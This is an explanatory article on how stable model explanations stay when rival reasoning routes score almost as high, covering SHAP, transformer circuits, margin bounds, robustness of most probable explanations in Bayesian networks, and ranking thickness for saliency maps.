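# Robustness of model explanations when nearby alternative reasoning routes are available

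## What it means for an explanation to stay preferred

An explanation of a machine-learning model's output is an account of how the model produced it. For an image classifier, the account may be a region of the picture; for a credit model, it is often a short list of the applicant's details; and for a language model, it may be a group of internal components or the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Explanation methods usually score many candidate accounts and report the highest-scoring one. Sometimes a second candidate scores almost as high, so a small change in the process can put it first.

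A neural network that labels a photograph as a goldfinch can give the same label with high confidence when only one small region is visible, and again when only a quite different region is visible. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) found such regions by dividing each picture into 49 squares and searching for minimal groups of squares that alone preserved at least 90% of the network's confidence on the full picture. Two regions that pass this test explain the label about equally well. An ordinary heatmap, which colours the pixels by importance, does not show the user that the regions were tied.

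A *route* is the set of features, internal components or written steps that, according to an explanation, led the model to its output. Each goldfinch region is a route. The *preferred route* is the one that a given scoring method ranks first, and the *runner-up* is the one it ranks second. The *route margin* is the preferred route's score minus the runner-up's. If the preferred region kept 95% of the confidence and the runner-up kept 93%, the route margin would be two percentage points.

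The *answer margin* is the model's score for its answer minus its score for a named alternative. It can be large even when the route margin is tiny. For example, the network may score "goldfinch" far above "canary" while two regions support the "goldfinch" label equally well.

A small change can alter a model's answer, or it can leave the answer the same but change the route behind it. Users will notice a different answer, but a different route stays hidden unless somebody runs the explanation again. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* for a model that turned down a loan application. SHAP is a widely used method that credits each input feature with its average effect on the prediction. It estimates that average by filling in the features it leaves out with values from a random sample of other records. On the first run, the top three features were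 the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration. On the second, with the same model and applicant, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. The decision was the same both times, and the model made it with high confidence.

Confidence is a poor guide to the second kind of change. Hwang and colleagues found that explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more from run to run. But on one of their credit datasets, several types of model had less stable explanations for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. They suggest this is because the features' scores can be small and close together even when the prediction is confident.

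### Routes inside a language model

Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and *MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons*, which transform the information at a single position. Each component adds its output to a running sum, which later components take as input. The model then converts the final sum into a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability. In a language model, the answer margin is therefore a difference between two logits.

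The most common test case is *indirect object identification*, such as predicting "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56 logits. They attributed most of this behavior to 26 heads, which together detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it, and copy the other name to the output.

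A group of heads like this is a *circuit*: a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to produce a behaviour. Researchers test the claim by interfering with the network. *Ablation* replaces a component's contribution with zero, an average, or the value it takes on another input ("resample ablation"). Wang and colleagues preferred averages, because zero is an arbitrary value that later components never had to process. They averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name appears twice and keeps the rest. When they ablated only the attention heads outside the circuit and left the MLP neurons working normally, the circuit still reached 87% of the full model's answer margin.

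*Patching* is a finer tool. The analyst runs the model on two inputs, replaces one component's activation (its numerical output) in one run with the value from the other, and lets the rest of the computation continue. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in two directions. If putting the value from an altered input into the normal run makes the behaviour fail, that indicates the component was *necessary*. If putting the normal value into the altered run restores the behaviour, that indicates the component was *sufficient* to produce it by itself. Both terms also apply to whole routes.

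A route can be sufficient without being necessary. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer, so the route margin defined above is zero. An analyst who finds one circuit and tests only whether it is sufficient will record a perfect score but miss half the mechanism.

The score for a real circuit can be a ratio. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) use the example of changing the input from "The books on the table" to "The book on the table", which should shift the model from plural verbs towards singular ones. They divide the shift that the circuit produces by the shift that the full model produces, so a ratio of 1 is a perfect match. If one circuit scores 0.90 and another 0.88, an analyst who reports the first prefers it by a margin of 0.02.

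Language models can also write out reasoning routes in plain text. A *chain of thought* is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Because models normally pick each token partly at random, an analyst can cut the text at a chosen point and have the model rewrite the rest repeatedly to see how often the outcome changes. This is called *resampling*, and it is unrelated to resample ablation despite the similar name.

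### What an analyst can perturb

A *perturbation* is a small change to the input, the network's internals, its training, the sampled text or the analyst's settings. Each is a different test, so an explanation that survives one may fail another.

Changing the input tests whether the explanation extends to neighbouring cases. An explanation can fail this test drastically. Wu and colleagues had GPT-2 small choose verbs in sentences built from different templates. The task looked the same to a human throughout, but the templates fell into two groups, and the circuits from one group shared almost no connections with those from the other. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reserves "stability" for this kind of test, with the model and method held constant, and uses "robustness" for changes to the model, the data or the method at a single input. Many authors use the words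 interchangeably.

Changing an internal component tests whether the route was necessary and whether another route takes over once it is gone. Changing the training run, for instance by retraining on the same data with a different random seed, tests whether the explanation applies to one particular network or to any network that learns the task. Finding a different route after retraining doesn't necessarily mean that either explanation is wrong, since two networks with the same accuracy may work differently. Changing the sampled text tests how much the answer depended on the particular steps the model wrote.

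Changing the analyst's settings leaves the model unchanged, so any change in the route comes from the method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that, for a Llama model on a number-comparison task, changing both how the method averaged its scores and how it patched cut the overlap with the typical circuit to 0.086, where 1 means identical. Hwang and colleagues separated this source of change from retraining by varying one random seed at a time. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on their smaller datasets, while SHAP's own sampling changed them more on the larger ones.

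### How large a margin is large enough

Ranking is discontinuous, so near-ties cause trouble even for methods whose scores are steady. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (Liang, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vote that goes from 51% against 49% to 49% against 51%, where a small change in the shares changes the winner.

How much movement a ranking can absorb follows from a short calculation. Let the preferred route score s₁ and the runner-up s₂, so that the route margin is m = s₁ − s₂. Suppose that a perturbation can move any route's score by at most e, up or down. At worst the preferred route drops to s₁ − e. No other route can end above s₂ + e, because every other route started at s₂ or lower. The preferred route therefore stays first whenever s₁ − e is greater than s₂ + e, which rearranges to:

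m > 2e

Scores of 0.62 and 0.55 differ by 0.07, so their order is guaranteed only if e is below 0.035. If e is 0.03, the worst case is 0.59 against 0.58, and the order holds. If e is 0.04, the worst case is 0.58 against 0.59, which reverses the order. The order may well survive at e = 0.04, since the two scores would have to move nearly the full distance in opposite directions to reverse it.

The inequality also applies outside explanations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteRelay*, prove it for a method that decides which parts of a long text a model should attend to, and their version covers the top k items as well as the top one. The inequality requires a trustworthy value of e, which is often hard to obtain. For example, the largest movement an analyst has seen in twenty reruns does not bound the movement in the next one.

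The condition can also be too strict, because it allows for the two scores to move in opposite directions when they often move together. If a change in the input lowers both scores by 0.20, then e is 0.20 and the condition fails badly, although the margin is still 0.07. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) makes this point about reporting a separate range for each feature, because the extremes of two ranges may belong to different states of the model and so never occur together. Where the mathematics permits, it is better to bound how much the difference between the scores changes. For certain models, including Bayesian networks, exact conditions replace the bound altogether. A measure called ranking thickness extends the margin from one input to the inputs around it.

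### Noise, and the number of close rivals

Many scores vary by a typical amount between runs but have no fixed limit on how far they can move. Suppose the long-run scores are again 0.62 and 0.55, and each run adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. The difference between the scores then has an average of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. The order reverses when the difference falls below zero, which is 0.99 standard deviations below its average and happens in about 16% of runs.

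Two analysts who each run the method once will disagree more often than that, about 27% of the time, because either one may get the reversed order. Averaging four runs apiece lowers the chance of a reversal to about 2.4%. If the noise in the two scores has a correlation of 0.5, even a single run reverses the order only about 8% of the time.

Under noise, each extra rival close to the top makes the preferred route more likely to lose first place, because any of them could come out ahead by chance. With one rival at 0.55, the preferred route loses first place 16% of the time. With two rivals at 0.55 the figure is about 26%, and with five it is about 42%, although the route margin is 0.07 in all three cases. Circuits are more exposed to this than short lists of features, because a large network contains an enormous number of possible circuits and many of them may score nearly the same. Under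 a hard limit e, extra rivals would not matter, because the calculation involves only the runner-up.

A cruder version of this argument makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. If each of ten estimated scores has at most a 1% chance of being off by more than e, then the chance that any of them is off by more than e is at most 10%. Otherwise, the 2e condition applies. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes a way to score features that depend on one another, builds its ranking guarantee this way, but must also assume a minimum gap between the true scores. Liang and colleagues object that real data often violate this assumption, and cite film ratings, where many of the top titles have nearly identical averages.

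One can test for the gap instead of assuming it. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use hypothesis tests to check after the fact whether the top-ranked features are in the right places despite sampling noise. They also give procedures that keep sampling until the error rate is acceptably low. Liang and colleagues instead return a set of top candidates, which grows when the leading scores are close. If two lists of scores are within a chosen distance of each other, their method guarantees that the sets it returns for them share at least one member. For two routes scored 0.62 and 0.55, it would report both once that distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) exceeds about 0.10. Reporting both tells readers less about which route came first but is less likely to mislead them.

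### Rivals and redescriptions

Two routes with nearly equal scores may be rival explanations or versions of the same one. In the sentence about Mary and John, the model might pick the name that occurs only once, or it might pick whichever name came first. Both accounts predict "Mary". If the names in the opening clause are swapped, so that John comes first and still does the giving, the first account predicts "Mary" and the second predicts "John", so an experiment can decide between them. By contrast, two circuits that differ only in which of several interchangeable connections they include make the same predictions everywhere, and switching between them changes little beyond the wording of the explanation.

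Bayat Makou and colleagues found what looks like a large-scale case of such redescription. They studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must produce D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models of the Pythia family, with separate circuits for common and rare tokens. These circuits looked specialised, but connections found for only one frequency band also helped in the others, and in every model but the smallest, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components in six of these models, then ran the same procedure, which detected the difference. They did not look for specialisation at the level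 of token positions or of features within a component, so finer differences could still exist.

Other tasks do seem to have real alternative mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits from one variant of a task on another. In 86 of 136 pairs, the transfer worked in only one direction, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. In some pairs, it worked in neither direction, which is much stronger evidence for separate mechanisms.

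The meaning of low overlap between circuits is therefore disputed. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits in GPT-2 that both solve indirect object identification with 100% accuracy but share only 4.1% of their connections. They conclude that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for the task. They may be right, but the results on copying show that circuits can look different and compute the same thing, so low overlap alone is not enough to support that conclusion. Supporting it would also require a test on which the two circuits should behave differently if their mechanisms are distinct.

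### Stable and wrong

An explanation can rank first under every perturbation and still misdescribe the model. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning. Researchers can't observe that reasoning directly, so they rely on substitute tests. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the fact that different criteria rank the same explanations differently, so a claim that an explanation is faithful is hard to interpret unless it names the test. One common test checks only whether the explanation and the model give the same outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this behavioural faithfulness and distinguishes it from explanatory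 faithfulness, which also requires the steps to match. Two parallel circuits, or two rules that both yield "Mary", can have equal behavioural faithfulness but differ in explanatory faithfulness.

The 2e condition does not help here because it concerns changes in the scores, and a scoring method with a constant bias can produce scores that do not change. *PAGR* (2026), which proves the condition for a document-retrieval system, gives this warning with its theorem.

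*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared the heatmaps that several popular image-explanation methods produced for a trained network with those they produced for an untrained network with random parameters. For some methods, the two barely differed, and both resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. Such a heatmap looks sensible and will look the same each time it is produced, but it cannot explain what the network learned.

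In a milder case from the SHAP experiments, Hwang and colleagues confirmed that replacing SHAP's random sample of records with a few cluster centres greatly reduces the variation between runs. They then compared the explanations with a reference that used all the training records. For a decision tree on their largest test of credit data, 89% of the explanations based on cluster centres departed from the reference's top three features by more than the researchers' threshold, compared with 6% of those from plain random sampling. A fair reply is that cluster centres define a different quantity, which these explanations estimate well. However, an applicant who takes such an explanation as the reason for a refusal could still be misled.

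An explanation method can be unstable and still accurate. Suppose a model has two parallel circuits that can each do the same task. A method that reports the first circuit on one run and the second on another would fail any stability test, even though each report names a circuit that does the task. A method that always reports the first circuit would pass, but people relying on it would not learn about the second.

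## The most probable explanation in a Bayesian network

A *Bayesian network* is a probability model drawn as a diagram, with an arrow into each variable from every variable that directly influences it. Each variable has a table of probabilities, with a row for each combination of values of its direct influences. An analyst can calculate exactly how far a number in these tables must change before a different explanation becomes the most probable. People build such networks for medical diagnosis and fault-finding, and the numbers are often rough. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011) describes a common method in which non-experts fill in the tables from statistics and textbooks, and medical experts then adjust them.

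An invented network for a water pump has three variables: power, valve and gauge. The power is on with probability 0.8. When it is on, the valve is open with probability 0.7, and the gauge reads high with probability 0.625 if the valve is open and 0.25 if it is closed. When the power is off, the valve is always closed and the gauge always reads low. The probability of a full assignment of values is the product of one entry from each variable's probability table. For "on, open, high" that is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.625 = 0.35.

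The *most probable explanation* (MPE) is the full assignment with the highest probability among those that fit the evidence. It explains the evidence, for example by giving the most likely state of the pump behind a gauge reading, rather than the network's own calculation. Kwisthout (2022) stresses this difference in *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, noting that the calculation that produced the explanation is still a black box to the user. An assignment is therefore a route in a looser sense than a circuit is, but competition between assignments is easy to study because each has a definite score, its probability.

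### How far one parameter can move

How much can one table entry change before the MPE does? Chan and Darwiche (2012) answer this in *On the Robustness of Most Probable Explanations*, a paper they first presented in 2006. Let t be the probability that the valve is open when the power is on, currently 0.7. The probability that it is closed is then 1 − t, so the two entries have to move together. Every full assignment contains t once, 1 − t once, or neither. With no evidence yet, the pump has five possible assignments:

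| Power | Valve | Gauge | Probability | At t = 0.7 | At t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | open | high | 0.5t | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| on | open | low | 0.3t | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| off | closed | low | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| on | closed | low | 0.6(1 − t) | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| on | closed | high | 0.2(1 − t) | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The valve is also closed in the "off" assignment, but that probability comes from a different row of the valve's table, so t doesn't affect it.

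Within each group, the other table entries are fixed, so the same assignment stays best whatever t is. The whole competition therefore comes down to three scores: k₁t for the best assignment that uses t, k₂(1 − t) for the best that uses 1 − t, and k₃ for the best that uses neither. Here k₁ = 0.5, k₂ = 0.6 and k₃ = 0.2, and the scores are 0.35, 0.18 and 0.20. An MPE from the first group remains an MPE as long as

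k₁t ≥ k₂(1 − t)  and  k₁t ≥ k₃

The first inequality requires t to be at least k₂/(k₁ + k₂) = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.545. The second requires it to be at least k₃/k₁ = 0.4. The MPE therefore holds until t falls below about 0.545, where two assignments tie. Raising t only widens the MPE's lead. If the MPE came from one of the other groups, its score would go on the left of both inequalities. An MPE that uses neither entry can stop being the most probable assignment if t moves far enough in either direction, because raising t increases the scores of one set of rivals and lowering it increases the scores of the other.

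When a variable has more than two values, each value has its own inequality, and the analyst must also decide how to adjust the other probabilities when one changes. The usual choice is to keep the others in proportion. For example, if the current probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the first rises to 0.8, the others become 0.15 and 0.05.

### A close runner-up can be harmless

At t = 0.7, the runner-up is "on, open, low", with a score of 0.21 and a route margin of 0.14. Changing t can never move it ahead of the preferred assignment, because their scores are 0.3t and 0.5t, a ratio of 3 to 5 for every positive t. Lowering t to 0.5 only shrinks the margin to 0.10. The next assignment, "off, closed, low", would tie with the preferred one only at t = 0.4. The assignment that takes over is fourth in the ranking, because its score rises as the preferred one's falls, so an analyst who tracked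 only the runner-up would miss the change. The general 2e condition does not use these relationships between scores, so it guarantees the order only down to about t = 0.583.

This protection applies to one parameter at a time. The first two assignments differ in the gauge reading, so a change in the gauge's table can affect their scores differently. If the probability of a high reading with the valve open drops from 0.625 to below 0.5, the runner-up wins. The runner-up is therefore the main threat under this perturbation, even though it is harmless under the other. It is also the threat in Chan and Darwiche's two-variable example, where the MPE scores 0.4 and the runner-up has a fixed score of 0.3. The MPE holds until its parameter falls from 0.8 to 0.6, at which point the two scores are equal.

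The argument also requires both assignments to use the parameter the same number of times. That is always true when each table entry is a separate parameter, but some models reuse one number in several places. A hidden Markov model, which explains a sequence of observations by a sequence of hidden states, often uses the same transition probabilities at every step. If t is one of them, one assignment might score 0.5t² and another 0.3t. Both contain t, but the first scores higher at t = 0.7 (0.245 against 0.21) and lower at t = 0.5 (0.125 against 0.15).

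New evidence can change the tolerance sharply. If the gauge reads low, three assignments remain, with scores of 0.21, 0.20 and 0.18, and "on, open, low" becomes the MPE. It remains the MPE only until t falls to two-thirds, where all three score exactly 0.20. That is a fall of about 0.033, compared with about 0.155 for the earlier MPE.

### Debugging a diagnosis, and what it costs

Chan and Darwiche applied their conditions to a network for diagnosing a car. The dashboard and lights had passed their tests and the engine had failed, but the most probable explanation (MPE) was that every component was working normally. They found nine single-parameter changes that would produce a different MPE, and judged that only three made sense: lowering the probability that the ignition works from 0.9925 to at most 0.9133, lowering the probability that the engine works (given a working battery and ignition)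 from 0.97 to at most 0.9108, or lowering the engine test's false-negative rate from 0.09 to at most 0.0285.

These numbers also explain why the MPE looked so odd. A working engine with a mistaken test contributes 0.97 × 0.09, or about 0.087, to an assignment's probability, while a broken engine contributes at most 0.03, so a mistaken test is more probable in this network than a broken engine. Whether that is an error depends on how the real test performs. That can't be determined from the conditions, which only reduce the set of numbers to check.

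The ignition's probability of failure would have to rise from 0.75% to 8.67%, more than elevenfold, although the required fall in its reliability looks small. The engine's probability of failure would have to rise about threefold. In their earlier paper, Chan and Darwiche proved that the relative change in a parameter's odds limits the relative change in the odds of any query (a probability computed from the network). In their example of a fire-alarm network, the evidence is a report of people leaving a building and no smoke. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 raises its probability given that evidence from 0.50 to 0.65. Measured as odds, both changes are slightly less than a doubling. The result limits how far a probability can move but does not determine which assignment is most probable.

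To find the k's, the algorithm rewrites the network as a diagram of additions and multiplications, then replaces every addition with a maximum. One pass up the diagram gives the MPE's probability, and one pass down gives the k's for every parameter. Chan and Darwiche show that the running time grows as n × exp(w), where n is the number of variables and w is the *treewidth*, a measure of how far the network is from being a tree. Large networks are manageable if they are nearly trees, but dense ones can be infeasible even when they are much smaller.

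The same two passes also give what the MPE's probability would be if any single observation had been different. If no alternative value gives a higher probability, withdrawing that observation leaves the MPE unchanged. For the pump, the MPE's probability is 0.21 with the low gauge reading but would be 0.35 with a high one. Withdrawing the reading would therefore change the MPE, so the reading was necessary for it.

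### Several parameters at once

Checking parameters one by one can miss a combination of changes that alters the most probable explanation. De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci demonstrate this in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models* with a network of two yes-or-no variables and three parameters. The most probable assignment has probability 0.495 and the runner-up 0.36. Changing any one or two parameters by 0.06 does not alter which assignment is most probable. If all three change by 0.06 in the worst directions, the runner-up becomes the most probable, with probability 0.4386. The two can first tie when all three change by 0.05.

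For each table, their test finds the largest ratio of a rival's entry to the preferred assignment's that the permitted changes allow. If both use the same entry, the ratio is 1, since any change affects them equally. Multiplying the ratios gives the rival's best case. The MPE is robust if none of its own entries can reach zero and every rival's product stays below 1. The test takes at most about as long as one ordinary MPE calculation per variable, and repeating it with larger or smaller changes locates the critical size. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) uses the same worst-case ratio for another family of probability models.

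De Bock and colleagues also tested whether more robust answers are more accurate. They trained a model to identify 23 facial movements from photographs of posed faces, and found that the median critical size fell steadily as the number of wrong labels rose from zero to four. Simple classifiers on a range of public datasets were also more accurate on cases with larger critical sizes. A small critical size is therefore a useful warning that an individual answer may be wrong, though a correlation across many cases cannot establish whether any one answer is correct.

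Pachter and Sturmfels (2018), in *Tropical Geometry of Statistical Models*, ask which parameter values make a given explanation the most probable. Taking logarithms turns each product of parameters into a sum, so the condition that one explanation is more probable than another becomes a linear inequality. The logarithms of the parameters that satisfy all these inequalities form a cone with flat sides, and a perturbation changes the explanation only if it crosses one of those sides. For a hidden Markov model with three yes-or-no observations and three hidden states, there are 16,777,216 possible rules for matching explanations to observations, but only 398 of them arise from any choice of parameters. The calculation does not require probabilities to sum to one, so some of the 398 may need parameter values that no real probability table could contain.

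### Unobserved variables, large assignments and wrong arrows

An MPE assigns a value to every variable, including many that the user did not ask about. A doctor may want only the most likely disease, with the other unobserved variables averaged out. Many authors call this answer the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) explanation, although De Bock and colleagues use that name for the MPE. The two can differ. In an example from Kwisthout, a part is in its default state with probability 0.6 and faulty otherwise. A hypothesis has probability 0.6 if the part is in its default state and 0.3 if it is faulty. The MPE is "hypothesis true, part in default state", with probability 0.36. But averaged over both states, the hypothesis has probability 0.48, so the MAP explanation is that it is false. If someone then inspects the part and finds it in its default state, as expected, the MAP explanation changes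 to true.

Kwisthout calls an explanation *MAP-independent* of an unobserved variable if it would stay the same whatever that variable's value. Valero-Leal, Bielza and colleagues (2023) show in *Efficient search for relevance explanations using MAP-independence in Bayesian networks* that testing variables one at a time is not enough. In one of their examples, learning B alone tells the analyst nothing about A, but once C is known to be false, the most probable value of A depends on B. These tests take a lot of computation. Finding a MAP explanation is generally much harder than finding an MPE, and testing its independence is about as hard as finding it.

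When an explanation assigns values to very many variables, knowing only that it changed doesn't show whether a few values changed or most of them did. *Block Stability for MAP Inference* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) studied models that estimate the depth of every pixel from a pair of photographs, under perturbations that could weaken any link between neighbouring pixels by up to half. The solutions for real images rarely if ever stayed exactly the same under all such perturbations. Yet in one example, the solutions before and after a perturbation agreed on over 95% of the pixels, and large blocks were stable throughout.

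All these guarantees assume that the network's structure is correct. A missing arrow can change which table entries are multiplied to get an assignment's probability, and this can change every k, so an MPE may have a wide tolerance in a network whose structure is wrong. *Uncertainty quantification for Markov Random Fields* (2020) allows for changes in the connections of a related type of model without arrows. But it bounds the effect on predicted quantities, which does not establish that the same assignment remains the most probable.

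### Why neural networks lack this guarantee

A large number of candidates does not by itself prevent an exact search. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion full assignments, but Chan and Darwiche's algorithm never has to list them. Since every assignment's score is a product of table entries, the algorithm can discard losing combinations early and still guarantee finding the most probable assignment.

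A neural network has no predefined set of candidate routes, so the analyst has to decide whether a route consists of attention heads, neurons or connections, and then search a small part of the possibilities. There is also no agreed score for ranking the routes. Explanations in a Bayesian network are ranked by probability, but the ranking of a language model's circuits can depend on the analyst's settings.

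Even with a fixed list and a fixed score, the three-group calculation would fail for a neural network. It needs each score to be a constant multiple of t or 1 − t, or not to depend on t at all, but later layers of a network respond nonlinearly to earlier ones. Halving one head's output might barely affect one route and disable another that uses the same head, so sharing a component does not preserve the ranking of two routes as sharing a table entry does. It is still worth sorting the rivals by whether they use the component under test. A runner-up that uses it may well weaken along with the preferred route, while a lower-ranked route that avoids it could overtake both.

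## Rankings of the input features behind a prediction

A neural network's inputs form a fixed list, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan form, unlike its internal routes. *Feature attribution* methods give each input, or feature, a score for its part in a prediction. For images, analysts usually display the scores as a heatmap called a *saliency map*. The preferred route is then the set of the k highest-scoring features. If a route's score is the sum of its features' scores, the runner-up replaces the feature ranked k with the one ranked k + 1, so the route margin is the difference between those two features' scores. This difference is usually tiny in a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels.

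The simplest saliency map uses the *gradient*, which measures how fast the predicted class's score changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter. If the score has stopped rising as a feature gets stronger, the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the feature would lower the score a lot. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging each pixel's gradient over a series of images between a reference image and the actual one, then multiplying by the pixel's difference from its reference value. *DeepLIFT* compares every unit's activation with its activation on the reference image and passes the differences back through the network to the pixels.

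### The same label with a different map

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that all three methods can produce very different maps for two images that look identical to a person and get the same label. Researchers already knew that imperceptible changes to an image could alter a network's label, but Ghorbani and colleagues looked for changes that would alter only the explanation.

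Their attack changes every pixel's value slightly in whichever direction makes the map more different, and repeats this 300 times. No pixel's value may change in total by more than a set limit, such as 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Among the images produced along the way that keep the original label, the attack selects the one whose map differs most. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the top k pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third raises the scores in a region the attacker picks. The third version moved the map's focus in a photograph of a trailer truck to a cloud above the truck without changing the photograph's label.

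The researchers compared maps in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the pixels, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common. On 512 correctly labelled photographs, even randomly raising or lowering each pixel's value by 8 kept, on average, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The deliberate attacks were far more effective, though integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack.

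A viewer would notice less difference than the 30% figure suggests, because random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Much of the reordering must therefore have happened within small areas. The attack on the centre of mass changed the maps much more visibly.

### Why a small change can reorder the features

The gradient points in the direction in which the network's score rises fastest. For many networks, the space of possible images divides into regions within which the score is roughly linear, and the gradient changes abruptly at the boundaries between them. A purely linear model has only one region, so its gradient map is the same for every image.

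For a small change δ to the input, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H (the *Hessian*) is a matrix recording how each slope changes as each input changes. Ghorbani and colleagues work this out for a single unit with the score S = g(w·x), where w holds the weights, x the pixels, and g is a curved function. Each pixel's gradient score then changes, relative to its size, by

(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

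Suppose there are 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, so that the squared weights sum to 1. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes w·δ equal to 100ε. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel and w·δ is typically about ε. An attacker who coordinates many imperceptible changes can therefore produce a large effect, which grows with the number of pixels. In line with this, the attacks were less effective on a dataset of much smaller images.

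Reordering the pixels takes at least two units whose relative influence shifts, so that the scores of pixels feeding one unit rise relative to those of pixels feeding the other. With a single unit, the expression above is the same for every pixel, so all the scores grow or shrink together and their order stays the same. In networks with several layers, the direction that changes the map most differs from the direction that changes the prediction score most, which helps an attacker alter the map without changing the label.

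### How well an order survives nearby

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, define the *ranking thickness* of two features as the probability that their order survives in a neighbourhood of the input. To estimate it, an analyst picks a random neighbour x′ and moves in a straight line from the original input x towards it. The analyst records the share of the line on which feature i still scores at least as high as feature j, then averages this share over many neighbours:

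Θ(i, j) = E[ ∫₀¹ 1{Iᵢ(x(t)) ≥ Iⱼ(x(t))} dt ],  with x(t) = (1 − t)x + t x′

Here Iᵢ is the score of feature i, and the expression in braces counts as 1 when true and 0 otherwise. The top-k version averages over every pair with one feature inside the top k and one outside it. It leaves out pairs within the top k because swapping those does not change which features are on the list.

For example, take three features and two equally likely neighbours, P and Q, and let the scores change steadily along each line:

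| Feature | Original input | Neighbour P | Neighbour Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A stays ahead of B all the way to P. On the way to Q, A's lead falls from 0.10 to −0.30, reaching zero a quarter of the way along. The thickness of the pair is therefore (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. A is always ahead of C, so the top-1 thickness is (0.625 + 1)/2, or about 0.81. B is always ahead of C too, so the top-2 thickness is 1. A user can rely on A and B being the two most important features, but not on A being the most important.

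The overall distance between two maps can hide differences in their top-ranked pixels. In one example in *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a perturbed image's map was 0.10 away from the original and shared 92% of its top 50 pixels. Another perturbed image's map was closer, at 0.07, but shared only 36%.

### Training a model for stable rankings

Chen and colleagues also used thickness to train models whose rankings are harder to disturb. Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so they replaced the share of the line with the average gap between the two scores along it. They derived a lower bound on this average: the gap at the original input, minus half the neighbourhood's radius times the rate at which the gap changes. If Q is one unit away in the example, the bound for A and B is 0.10 − ½ × 0.40 = −0.10, which equals the average gap on the way to Q.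 Unlike the 2e condition, this bound does not penalise scores for moving together.

The R2ET training method therefore rewards wide gaps in importance between the top k features and the rest, and penalises curvature (a large Hessian). The attack used to test it tries to push features out of the top k without changing the prediction. The table gives the percentage of top k features that stayed there, with k = 8 for the first three datasets and k = 50 for the others.

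| Dataset | Ordinary training | Less curvature only | Wider gaps only | Both (R2ET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 87.6 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank (customers) | 83.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.2 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST (digits) | 59.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 66.5 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ADHD (brain networks) | 45.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
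| BP (brain networks) | 69.4 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

Reducing curvature alone made the rankings slightly less robust on all three tabular datasets, which supports the view that the gaps matter in their own right. But R2ET did not always produce the most robust rankings, and on the Bank data it did worse than ordinary training. Chen and colleagues report that the model with the most robust ranking consistently had the highest thickness, and they think R2ET sometimes failed because it does not optimise thickness directly. The example shows how this can happen, since widening A's lead over C raises the average gap just as much as widening A's lead over B, but only B is close enough to overtake A.

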